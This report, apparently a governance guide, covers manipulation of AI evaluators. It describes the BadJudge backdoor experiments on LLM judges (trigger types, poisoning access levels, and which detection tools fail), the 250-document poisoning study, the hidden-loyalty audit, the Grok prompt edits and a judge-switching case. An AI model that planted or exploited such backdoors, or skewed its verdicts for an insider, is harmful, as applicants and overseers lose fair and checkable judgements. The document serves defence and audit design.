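Secret weights would make this harder, but they would also hide changes by the owner, and the changes that investigators documented at the World Bank came from inside. The Bank also sold advice to governments, including advice on improving the conditions that Doing Business measured, and most employees the investigators interviewed raised this as a conflict of interest. If the weights had been secret, these paying clients would have had the best chance of learning them.

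A fund can keep its weights secret during the call and still prove that it did not change them, by first publishing a hash of the file that contains them and then publishing the file with the results. The file must contain a long random string. Without it, an applicant could find the weights by computing the hash of every possible file, since there are only 231 ways to divide a total of 1 among three criteria in steps of 0.05. The method works best for a single round, because applicants in the next round will have seen the weights.

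If the evaluator is a language model, publishing its full prompt also lets applicants rehearse against it. Keeping the prompt secret may protect less than expected, however. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the most effective attack combined fixed pieces of text and needed no feedback from the judge, while several attacks that searched for the best wording did worse. Those searches used limited computation, so a patient attacker who knew the prompt might do better.

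For most funds, the best compromise is to publish the criteria, their numerical weights and a hash of the prompt before the call, and to keep only the prompt's exact wording secret until the results are out. Applicants will then write for the criteria, which does little harm if the criteria describe what the fund wants and someone checks the claims. This requires a written list of weights, which doesn't exist if the evaluator learned from past decisions how much each criterion matters.

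## Corrupted training examples: the BadJudge experiments and a Deep Funding juror

Developers usually teach an evaluator from past decisions in one of two ways. In fine-tuning, they train an existing language model further on thousands of examples, each pairing a case with a verdict. The training software slightly adjusts the model's parameters (*θ* in the earlier notation) to make the recorded verdicts more likely. A developer with only a few examples, such as the river fund's thirty old applications, can put them in the prompt (*p*) instead, which leaves *θ* unchanged.

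Neither method checks whether a mark was deserved. If every example that contains a certain odd phrase has top marks, the model may learn to reward the phrase, which then works as a backdoor. Examples in a prompt can have a similar effect. Al Masoud and colleagues describe an experiment in which poisoned examples in an older model's prompt made it write programs with hidden defects. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time.

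### Three levels of access

In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in models that mark other models' answers. Their main judge was Mistral-7B, a small open model, which they fine-tuned on 100,000 examples. Each example contained an instruction, an answer, a reference answer and a marking rubric, followed by written feedback and a score from 1 to 5. The attacker in the experiment owned a model that the judge would mark, and had trained it to include a trigger in every answer. The trigger was a rare word, a style of writing or a type of sentence structure.

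An attacker who can only publish text on the web controls the answers that end up in the training examples, but not their scores. The team simulated this by adding the trigger to answers that already had top marks. A dishonest annotator, who writes or marks examples for the developer, controls both the text and the score but can't choose which examples the developer uses. Someone who supplies the finished parameters controls everything. Here the team changed only examples that had scored below 5, so that only the trigger could explain the new top mark.

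In each case they poisoned 10% of the examples, or about 10,000. The judge then marked the attacker's answers to 80 questions. The table gives the average score for answers containing the trigger, from a clean judge and then from a poisoned one.

| The attacker controls | Rare word | Writing style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1.31 → 2.33 | 1.55 → 1.24 | 1.39 → 1.34 |
| Text and scores | 1.35 → 2.96 | 2.38 → 4.62 | 1.38 → 1.70 |
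| Everything | 1.51 → 4.90 | 1.77 → 4.00 | 1.77 → 4.71 |

The answers were poor. GPT-4o-mini, which had no part in the poisoned training, gave them between 1.6 and 1.7 on average.

An attacker who controlled only the text achieved little. The rare word raised the average score by one point, but only one answer in 80 received a 5, and the other two triggers slightly lowered the score. An organisation can therefore protect itself by not letting the people who supply the example cases mark them.

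Choosing the examples at random is less reliable. When the trigger was a rare word, random choice cut the share of top marks from 94% to 25%. But when the trigger was a writing style, the annotator given random examples did better than the attacker who chose them.

The same method can hurt a competitor. Tong and colleagues trained the judge to give the lowest score to any answer containing the trigger. When the attacker controlled the scores, the judge did so at least 95% of the time. A clean judge had already given the lowest score to between 64% and 81% of these answers, so the attack accounts for only part of that rate. In a grant competition, the attacker would also have to get the trigger into a rival's application, perhaps through a template that applicants share.

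### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

An accuracy test runs the evaluator on cases with trusted verdicts and counts how often the two agree. Let *r* be the share of test cases that contain the trigger, *a* the evaluator's accuracy without the trigger and *b* its accuracy with it. The measured accuracy is

(1 − *r*) × *a* + *r* × *b*

If no test case contains the trigger, *r* is zero and the measured accuracy is *a*, however bad *b* is. Suppose the trigger is a phrase that appears by chance in one case in 10,000, and that the evaluator is right 90% of the time without it and never with it. Measured accuracy then falls by 0.009 percentage points on average. A test of 1,000 cases has only about a 10% chance of including the phrase. If it does, the tester sees one more wrong verdict on top of the 100 or so expected anyway.

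Tong and colleagues got almost exactly this result with a model that screens prompts for toxic content. After they poisoned 10% of its training examples, the model passed 83% of toxic prompts as safe when the trigger was present, up from 45%. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts went from 92.72% to 92.74%.

Some of their other backdoors were less well hidden. Before poisoning, the Mistral judge's scores on answers without the trigger matched GPT-4o-mini's 42.5% of the time. After poisoning with the rare word and full access, they matched 45% of the time, a difference of two answers in 80. With sentence structure as the trigger, the match rate fell to 25%. The team also poisoned a judge that picks the better of two answers. It then chose the attacker's model over a rival 95% of the time, up from 22.5%, but its accuracy on clean pairs fell from 79% to 54%, barely better than chance.

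According to the paper's abstract, poisoning 1% of the examples, about 1,000, can triple the attacker's score. The main text and appendix give inconsistent details. In the main text, the average score rises from 1.4 to 4.6 with only a marginal loss of accuracy. In the appendix, it rises from 2.03 to 4.54, and agreement with GPT-4o-mini on clean answers falls from 45% to 22.5%. If the appendix is right, an ordinary accuracy test could have caught this attack, provided the tester knew how well a clean judge performed. An organisation that buys a finished judge may have no clean version to compare it with.

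A second judge can expose a backdoor even if nobody knows the trigger, because the attacker has to put the trigger in a real application to benefit from it. In the experiment, the poisoned judge gave the attacker's answers an average of 4.9, while GPT-4o-mini gave them 1.61. A fund could have a second evaluator score every application that is about to win, and ask a person to examine any large gap between the two scores. The second evaluator must have learned from different examples, since two models trained on the same poisoned data could share the backdoor.

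### Removing a backdoor

Tong and colleagues first tried to detect the triggers. One tool, which flags words that make a sentence less natural, flagged 94% of answers that contained the rare word, but also 83% of answers that did not. Another tool, which looks for sudden changes inside the model as it reads, never found the rare word and raised false alarms on 20% of clean answers. A larger model that compared each score with its written feedback found only 26% of the answers with the rare word.

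Further fine-tuning on clean examples worked better. The share of answers with the rare word that got top marks fell from 94% to 6%, although their average score was still 2.79, compared with 1.51 from the judge that had never been poisoned. For this defence, the organisation needs examples it knows are clean, which may be hard to find after an annotator has corrupted some.

The team recommends merging, which means averaging the parameters of two models that started from the same base:

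*θ* = 0.5 × *θ*₁ + 0.5 × *θ*₂

In the test, *θ*₁ came from a judge that scored single answers and *θ*₂ from one that compared pairs. The judges were trained separately, and averaging their weights can dilute a change that training made in only one of them. Although both judges were poisoned, the merged model gave no top marks to single answers containing the rare word, and the average score for those answers fell from 4.9 to 1.62. Its agreement with GPT-4o-mini on clean answers was 54%, higher than before the attack.

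Merging reduced the attack's success to nearly zero only when the model scored single answers, a limit the abstract doesn't mention. When the merged model compared pairs, it still chose the attacker's model 59% of the time, compared with 22.5% before any poisoning. Where the attacker had controlled only the text, merging raised the pairwise rate from 31% to 46%. A fund that relies on merging should therefore have the model score each application separately, and test the merged model on known triggers first.

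### What 250 documents can do

Most organisations build their evaluator on a model that someone else trained on text from the web. An attacker may be able to corrupt that text years before the organisation chooses a model.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) is the largest published test so far of this kind of attack. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other bodies trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary prose, followed by a trigger and then random gibberish.

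The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the training text, for example 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length, whereas the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text.

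The team also fine-tuned finished models to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Here too, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Many evaluators learn by fine-tuning, so a fund that suspects some of its examples are poisoned can't assume that adding more clean ones will make the poisoned ones harmless.

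None of this proves that 250 documents could corrupt a judge. Producing gibberish is easy to learn, since any random string will do. A useful backdoor in a judge has to raise one applicant's score while the model still writes sensible feedback and marks everyone else as before. Souly and colleagues say nobody knows whether more complex behaviour requires more poisoned documents.

The main experiment also stopped before the stage at which companies train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In a smaller test, the team planted a different backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text gradually weakened it. Earlier studies disagree about whether backdoors survive a company's later training. The researchers state that they did not demonstrate an attack from start to finish.

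The BadJudge experiments don't settle the question either. Their smallest attack used about 1,000 examples and let the attacker choose the scores. Souly and colleagues cite an older experiment that comes closer, in which 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to make a model treat chosen words or phrases as negative. That is a simple judgement, so a small number of examples may be enough to create a crude bias, such as marking down every application that mentions a particular rival.

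### Tampering with the parameters

Someone with access to the model's parameter file can skip all this and replace the file with a poisoned one. Tong and colleagues mention hacking and sabotage by an employee as ways this could happen. They also describe an easier route, in which an attacker uploads a poisoned model to a public library and waits for an organisation to download it.

A hash published in advance would reveal if the file was later replaced, but it would not reveal if the file was already poisoned. To rule that out, the organisation needs to examine the file's contents.

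The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to uncover it. Auditors found it only when they had access to the model's parameters and training data. A team that could only question the model failed.

This was one model with one hidden goal, so it doesn't show that auditors with full access will always succeed. Most organisations that rent an evaluator over the internet have no more access than the team that failed. They can't merge models or inspect the training examples, and many can't fine-tune the model either. For a meaningful audit, an organisation needs a contract that gives it, or at least an independent auditor, access to the parameters and training data. An owner could also have ordered a hidden loyalty to be planted in the model, which would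 give the owner a reason to refuse the audit.

### One juror's 999

A training example can distort the results without any attack. Deep Funding divides money among the open-source software projects that Ethereum, a blockchain, depends on. Experts can't assess these thousands of projects one by one, so the scheme asks human jurors to compare a small number of pairs and uses their answers to train and select AI models that propose a share for every project.

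In the first trial, an app showed jurors two projects and asked which was more valuable to Ethereum, and by how many times. *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025), by a volunteer on the project, reports that the multiple could be anything from 1 to 1,024.

One Deep Funding juror rated Solidity, the main programming language for Ethereum, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, by the developer who later rebuilt the app that jurors used, reports that Solidity received roughly 25% of the funding once this answer was combined with all the others. No AI was involved in the rating or in combining the answers. Nobody has suggested that the juror was dishonest, and the developer points out that the app didn't let jurors see what effect their answers would have.

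This account doesn't include what Solidity's share would have been without the 999, so the effect of the 999 is hard to measure. It's also unclear how much money was at stake. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, an update by the organisers, says the trial's money followed the predictions of the winning AI model. The 25% may therefore be the share the jurors' answers implied, not the amount Solidity was paid.

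### How one comparison moves every share

A small example shows why a single answer can matter so much. It is an illustration, not Deep Funding's own calculation.

Three projects, A, B and C, share a fund. A juror says that A is twice as valuable as B, that A is twice as valuable as C, and that B and C are equal. These answers are consistent, so A gets 50% and the others get 25% each.

Jurors' answers usually contradict one another, and the fund needs a rule for combining them. A common choice is least squares on logarithms. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so that "twice as valuable" and "half as valuable" are equally far from "equal". If *a*, *b* and *c* are the logarithms of the three projects' values, the rule picks the values that make this sum as small as possible:

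(*a* − *b* − ln A/B)² + (*a* − *c* − ln A/C)² + (*b* − *c* − ln B/C)²

Here A/B, A/C and B/C are the juror's answers. In the solution for three projects, A's value is the cube root of (A/B × A/C), B's is the cube root of (B/C ÷ A/B), and C's is the cube root of (1 ÷ (A/C × B/C)). Each project's share is its value divided by the total.

Suppose the juror says that A is 999 times as valuable as C and doesn't change the other two answers. The values become 12.6, 0.79 and 0.10, and the shares are about 93%, 6% and 1%.

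B's share falls from 25% to 6%, although the juror still says that A is worth twice as much as B and that B and C are equal. The three answers now contradict one another by a factor of about 500, and least squares spreads the contradiction evenly across them. A comes out worth 16 times as much as B and 126 times as much as C, and B comes out worth 8 times as much as C. Each of these ratios differs from the juror's answer by a factor of about 8.

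### Caps, more jurors and a gentler penalty

The simplest remedy is to cap the ratio. Asking more jurors also helps, because least squares then works with the average of the logarithms of their answers. In the table below, one juror says 999 and the rest give the original answers.

| How the fund combines the answers | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One juror, original answers | 50% | 25% | 25% |
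| One juror, A/C = 999 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| The same, capped at 100 | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| The same, capped at 10 | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| Five jurors, one says 999 | 65% | 21% | 14% |
| Twenty jurors, one says 999 | 54% | 24% | 22% |
| Five jurors, one says 999, Huber loss | 52% | 25% | 23% |

A cap limits the damage but also changes the answers of jurors who are right. Some projects may be hundreds of times as valuable as others, and a cap of 10 would take money from the most important ones. Deep Funding's limit of 1,024 was too high to affect the 999.

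The last row of the table replaces squared errors with Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so an extreme answer has much less influence. In the example, an error is large if it exceeds a factor of two. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta say in *Deep Funding* that they chose Huber loss for a prediction market on the projects' shares, and squared errors for a separate contest between AI models. Both use logarithms.

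Huber loss needs other answers to compare with the extreme one. With only one juror, 93%, 6% and 1% would still be among the best fits, because three contradictory answers don't show which one is wrong. The median has the same limitation, since it needs at least three answers to withstand one outlier.

Deep Funding had few answers for each pair. According to *deepfunding jury analysis*, 30 jurors cast 402 votes on 35 core projects, which can form 595 pairs. Only 60 of those pairs had exactly two votes. The two jurors agreed on which project was more valuable in 63% of these, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement was 89% among less central projects whose importance varied more, but that figure comes from just 28 pairs. Jurors who took longer did not give noticeably better answers.

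Jurors in general also exaggerated. The median answer was that one project was 5 times as valuable as the other, while the best fit to all the answers implied a typical ratio of 1.8. A cap or Huber loss does little about an exaggeration that most jurors share. An AI model trained on these answers may learn to exaggerate too. If the organisers test the model on other answers from the same jurors, exaggerating may even raise its score.

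The organisers have discussed dropping the multiplier and asking jurors only which project is more valuable. A vote of 999 would then count the same as a vote of 2. They kept the multiplier because they feared that money would otherwise spread too evenly, which would reward anyone who splits one project into several.

### New safeguards, new access

Deep Funding changed how it collects answers for its next round, which had $350,000 to divide among 98 projects. The new app, Verdict, gives jurors a summary of each project and an AI model's opinion of which is more valuable and by how much. A committee of three then reads the jurors' explanations and accepts only well-argued comparisons.

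Both changes make another accidental 999 less likely to count, but they also give more people influence over the result. The AI is prompted to disagree with a single set of weights less than 10% of the time, so its suggestions follow those weights closely. The jurors' answers will settle bets that AI developers have placed on the projects' shares. If one of those developers supplied the suggestions, jurors might move their answers towards the shares that developer had bet on. The organisers had invited developers from earlier contests to contribute models, but none had done so when the app's developer wrote about it.

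Two of the three committee members come from the Dev Tools Guild, an association whose projects took part in the trial and went on to the new round. There is no sign that they have favoured anyone. The organisers call the committee a stopgap, acknowledge that it "holds significant power" and have asked for advice on its design.

Verdict's developer also wants to require every project to have someone complete the comparisons before it can receive money. These people know the software well, and the rule would solve a serious shortage of jurors. But it would fill the jury with people who gain from the outcome, and one of them could enter 999 on purpose. If the organisers adopt this rule, they should exclude each juror's comparisons of their own project and its closest rivals when calculating the shares.

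### Checking the river fund's thirty examples

The river fund has only thirty examples, so it can test how much each one matters. It removes one example from the prompt, runs the evaluator on last year's 200 applications and notes which of the 20 winners change. It then puts the example back and removes the next. If removing a single example changes five winners while most others change one or none, someone should read that example and ask the expert who marked it to explain the mark. The fund also needs a baseline, as in the name-swap test.

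The fund should repeat this test with all of one expert's examples removed. If an expert slightly raised the marks of every angling project, there may be no single example that stands out. A large organisation with 100,000 examples can't retrain its model once per example, but it can retrain it once per major contributor.

This test will miss a backdoor unless last year's applications contain the trigger. The fund can make a backdoor less likely by having three experts mark each old application without seeing one another's marks, and using the median, so that a dishonest expert needs an accomplice. It should also choose the applications at random and remove any text an expert has added, so that nobody who controls the marks can also plant a phrase.

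All of these checks apply to the examples that the fund tested, but an employee who can edit the prompt can still replace one of those examples afterwards.

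## Unauthorised changes to a deployed version: Grok in 2025

An employee who can edit an evaluator's prompt can change its verdicts without retraining it. Elon Musk's company xAI said this happened twice in 2025 to its chatbot, Grok.

Since March 2025, users of the social network X have been able to tag Grok under a post and ask whether the post is true. Grok acts as an AI evaluator when it answers, because it gives a verdict on a claim. xAI did not build it mainly for fact-checking (DFRLab, *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, 2025). Renault, Mosleh and Rand, in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests on X to Grok or Perplexity, a rival assistant, between February and September 2025. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, in *Asking Grok* (2026), found that 17.8% of a sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok in all languages were requests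 to verify something.

Users have little to check these verdicts against. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) found that only 30.4% of the Grok answers they examined from early 2026 named a source or gave a link. They also cite a test on 188 posts in which Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. Disagreement is so common that an edit that changed a few verdicts would be hard to spot.

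### February and May

Grok receives each question together with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions written by xAI. In February 2025, X users found an instruction in the prompt to ignore any source that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots, according to VentureBeat.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the line was real. According to Fortune (2025), he said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added it without asking anyone, and that xAI removed it once users pointed it out. According to eWeek, he also said that code reviewers had missed the change and that Musk was not involved. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes the restriction as brief.

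The second edit was much more noticeable. On 14 May, Grok began inserting remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. Newsday reports that Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, shared a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got a reply about white farmers. Aric Toler, a New York Times journalist, spotted the pattern first, and Gizmodo's *Grok AI Is Replying to Random Tweets With Information About ‘White Genocide’* describes how its staff reproduced it. By the afternoon the remarks had stopped and most of the replies containing them were gone, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

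xAI explained itself the next day in a statement that VentureBeat reproduces. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. This person had circumvented the company's review process. The edit therefore seems to have lasted about half a day.

The statement named nobody and did not include the wording of the edit. Gizmodo notes that a day earlier Grok had contradicted a post about murdered farmers that Musk had shared. The timing encouraged speculation about Musk, but it does not show who made the edit. Grok's replies attributed the edit to a "rogue employee", but they are not independent evidence, because a chatbot cannot identify who edited its prompt.

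### July

Grok failed again in July, and xAI blamed a software update. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the weekend of 4 July the company added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Soon afterwards, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks.

xAI said that an update on 7 July had accidentally brought old instructions back into use, and that the update ran for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. KEYT lists some of these instructions. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

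Musk gave a different explanation on 12 July, according to Maginative. He wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model. KnowTechie reports that the historian Angus Johnston also disputed the idea that users had manipulated Grok, citing unprovoked hateful posts.

The cause could therefore have been the old instructions, the new line, the model's parameters or some combination. xAI could test this by rerunning the same posts and removing one possible cause at a time, but outsiders could not because they had neither the code nor the parameters.

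| Change in 2025 | xAI's account | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| February | An employee added a line without asking, and reviewers missed it | The line was in the prompt and later disappeared |
| May | Someone bypassed review | Grok's replies, until most of them disappeared |
| July | A software update restored old instructions | Grok's replies and the new line in the published prompt |

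According to xAI's account, the July incident was an error rather than an attack, since nobody had broken a rule or tried to hide anything. The effect on users was the same, so an organisation needs controls that catch both errors and attacks.

### Why one edited line is enough

Tong and colleagues had to poison thousands of training examples and retrain their judge to plant a backdoor. Someone who edits a prompt needs only access to the file, and the change affects every verdict from the next question onwards. In the earlier notation, *p* becomes *p*′ and the verdict becomes

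*f*(*e*, *w*, *θ*, *p*′, *o*)

The parameters *θ* are unchanged, so a hash of the parameter file still matches. If xAI's account is right, anyone who checked only that hash on 14 May would have found nothing wrong.

The New York Times measured how far system prompts alone can change Grok's answers. Reporters sent Grok 41 political questions, combined with system prompts that xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. When they asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok avoided choosing under the May prompt, but under the 6 July prompt it answered that the left had been associated with more violence.

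The edits had a large but imprecise effect. By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, but its answers to about a third had moved to the left, according to the passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes.

xAI had authorised these edits, and some followed complaints from Musk about particular answers. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, Here & Now (2025) reports. A grant fund whose owner did this would be changing the criteria after seeing the verdict.

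Users found the February edit by reading the prompt, and the May edit because it affected answers to unrelated questions. An edit as narrow as February's might have gone unnoticed for much longer if nobody outside the company could read the prompt. An insider could also add a line just before one case and delete it afterwards.

A name-swap test could have exposed the February edit. This would involve giving Grok two invented reports with the same evidence, one accusing Musk and the other accusing a stranger, and checking whether it treated them alike. The test would miss an instruction that named nobody, such as one to favour projects with a particular kind of partner.

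### What became of xAI's promises

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review. It also promised a team to monitor Grok around the clock and respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

xAI published prompts for about six months. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited the company in November with regularly releasing the full text, while Google DeepMind and Meta released none for their frontier systems. But on xAI's GitHub page, as it stood in September 2026, the last update to the prompts was dated 18 November 2025. The company was still updating other projects there. Since it had changed Grok's prompt several times in July 2025 alone, it is unlikely to have left the prompt untouched for almost ten months. More probably, it stopped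 publishing the changes.

In a similar case, DiResta and Robertson (2026) report that articles on Grokipedia, xAI's machine-written encyclopedia, appear to have stopped updating in April 2026 without any announcement.

Outsiders can't see whether xAI kept its promise about review. *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), a congressional letter from Senator Hickenlooper's office, asked the company which checks it had introduced after May, but the July update had already reached users. The new checks may have covered only the prompt file, in which case a change to the surrounding code could bypass them, or they may have covered the code too and failed within two months.

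The monitoring team also started poorly. The July update ran for 16 hours, longer than the May edit seems to have lasted. In March 2026 X was again investigating racist and offensive posts that Grok had produced in response to users, according to OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). A monitoring team can shorten such an episode, but it usually learns of a bad answer only after users have seen it.

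### The published prompt and the prompt in use

A published prompt is useful only if it matches the one in use. In July 2025 Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts for one of the old instructions the company had blamed, but didn't find it. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand. Willison recommended a system that publishes each new prompt automatically when it goes live.

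This would remove delays, but the system would publish only the files it was told to publish. A model may also receive search results, the user's post and text from other software. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, suspected that the May instruction had reached Grok this way. According to Futurism's *Smoking Gun?*, he thought that a separate AI system was writing a "Post Analysis" for Grok to read, and that someone had changed that system's instructions. Grok's own system prompt would then have shown no sign of the change. His theory is unproven, but publishing selected files could also have missed the cause of the July failure, when by xAI's account a code update brought back the old instructions.

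Asking a chatbot to recite its prompt worked in February, but it is an unreliable way around the problem because a model can invent a plausible prompt. Fraser believed that Grok did this in May, piecing together instructions from the evidence available to it.

An organisation should therefore store the complete text the model received for each verdict, including anything other software added. Publishing a hash of this text together with the parameters, settings and code would let an auditor confirm later that nobody has altered the record.

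### Approval, logging and test cases

Two people should approve each new version before it runs. The release software should enforce this by rejecting any version without valid signatures from both, because the person who made the May edit bypassed a written rule.

Two reviewers give less protection than they seem to if both answer to the manager who wants the edit, as the World Bank's reviewers did. One of the approvers should therefore work outside the team that runs the evaluator. A simple automatic check can help them by flagging any prompt that names a person, company or party, and it would have caught the line added to Grok's prompt in February.

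Each approval and release should go into a log that nobody can quietly rewrite. A common design links the entries with hashes. If *r*ₙ is the newest entry and *h*ₙ₋₁ is the hash stored with the one before, the new hash is

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

where *H* is the function that computes hashes. Anyone who changes an old entry also changes its hash, and therefore every later hash. A person who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the organisation should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as its auditor. The log also needs to cover every release. Otherwise, an insider can leave the old entries alone and simply not record the new one.

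The approvers should also see how the new version handles a fixed set of past cases. For the river fund, these could be the 200 old applications it uses to test new weights. If the new prompt changes more winners than rerunning the old one does, someone needs to explain the difference before the new prompt goes live.

This test would have easily caught the May edit, since a single photo of a dog show was enough to reveal it. It would have caught the February edit only if the set included a question about Musk or Trump and misinformation. The fund should therefore include cases involving its board members, its suppliers and their rivals, and keep some of them secret so that an insider can't write an edit that avoids them all. The fund must also run the test on the complete system. If xAI had tested only the model with its published prompt, it would have missed the old instructions that the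 July update restored.

### When there is no time for review

A harmful version keeps producing verdicts while a fix is being reviewed, so the pressure to skip review is strongest when a new mistake is most likely. Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that xAI's first fix after the July failure moved Grok's political answers sharply to the left, and that the company reversed it days later.

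A hurried edit may also hide a fault without fixing it. In February Grok said that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty. Futurism's *Get Grokked* found that its instructions now told it to reply that an AI may not make that choice. On 15 July xAI published another quick edit, after finding that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's or xAI's views when users asked for its own. It added an instruction to rely on independent analysis (Willison, 2025). Both edits may have been sensible, but neither changed the model's parameters.

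An organisation can act quickly without giving up review if it lets one person acting alone only switch the evaluator off or restore the last approved version. Neither action requires new text. The person must be able to restore the whole version, including the code, because restoring the prompt alone might not have removed the instructions that caused trouble in July. Any new wording should need two approvals, even in an emergency. Otherwise, an attacker could provoke a crisis, for example by flooding the evaluator with hostile questions, and get an edit through the faster process.

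Most funds can tolerate switching the evaluator off. If the river fund stops marking for three days, applicants wait three days longer. A service that answers the public within seconds is under more pressure to stay online, so it has a greater need for an approved older version that is ready to run.

### Recalling verdicts

Restoring a good version doesn't undo the verdicts the bad one has already given. In the count by Renault and colleagues, users sent Grok and Perplexity an average of about 4,600 English-language fact-check requests every 16 hours. Deleting bad replies stops new readers from seeing them but doesn't correct what earlier readers learned, and removes evidence that outsiders could have examined. Bobek and colleagues found that Grok's replies rarely reach anyone beyond the person who asked, so a correction sent to that person would reach most of the people a bad reply had misled.

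To recall verdicts, an organisation needs to know which version produced each one. If an employee at the river fund changes the prompt during marking, and the evaluator marks 60 of the 200 applications before anyone notices, the fund should mark those 60 again under the approved version. It should then rank all 200 again, because one applicant's higher mark can push another below the funding line. It should also wait, perhaps two weeks, between announcing the winners and paying them, because recovering 40,000 euros from a village association that has already bought its trees would be much harder than withholding the payment.

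All of this relies on the fund's own records of which version ran. An applicant who doubts those records needs a way to test the evaluator from outside the fund.

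## Proving which model gave the verdict: tests of commercial model services

In April 2025 Meta entered its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, on the LMArena leaderboard in a different version from the one it released to the public. LMArena is a website where visitors compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one, so the judges are people rather than an AI.

Meta's launch statement, quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*, credited an "experimental chat version" with a score of 1417. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In these, the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena also added the public version, which The Decoder found in 32nd place on 12 April. The difference in quality may be smaller than the ranking suggests, because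 leaderboard scores are often close.

Meta had not broken a clear rule. The heise online article *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that the entry's name included "Experimental". LMArena said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please human voters. LMArena changed its policy as a result.

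On LMArena, Meta was the party being judged, and it supplied a different version of its model from the one it released. The company that runs an AI evaluator can also switch models, using a cheaper one than the organisation approved or one that favours somebody. LMArena could settle the question by testing the model Meta had released, but an organisation that rents its evaluator over the internet usually sees only the text it returns.

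### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a two-sample test. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, repeating each prompt several times because a model's answers vary. If the service runs the same model with the same settings, its answers should differ from the trusted copy's no more than the trusted copy's answers differ from one another.

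The auditor needs a number for how far apart the two sets are. Gao and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It starts from a score *k* for how similar two answers to the same prompt are. Their *k* lines the two answers up and counts the positions where they contain the same character or word fragment. If *x* and *x*′ are answers from the trusted copy, and *y* and *y*′ are answers from the service, then

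MMD = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

The first two terms average the similarity between answers from the same source, and the third averages the similarity between answers from different sources. If both sources are the same model, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero, apart from chance variation.

Suppose a prompt allows only "yes" or "no", and *k* is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. The trusted copy answers "yes" 80% of the time and the service 60%. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and two from the service with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. One answer from each source matches with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. The MMD is therefore 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08.

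Even if two sources are the same, the MMD between their samples will differ slightly from zero by chance. To measure this effect, the auditor can pool all the answers to each prompt, split them into two groups at random and recalculate the MMD. After 1,000 shuffles, the auditor rejects the claim that the sources are the same if fewer than 5% of the shuffled values are at least as large as the original.

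Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered themselves. Some were compressed, storing each parameter with fewer digits to save memory, and others added a watermark to their output, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. With an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. It detected nearly every swap between different models, although pairs within the Llama family were harder to tell apart.

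### What the audits found

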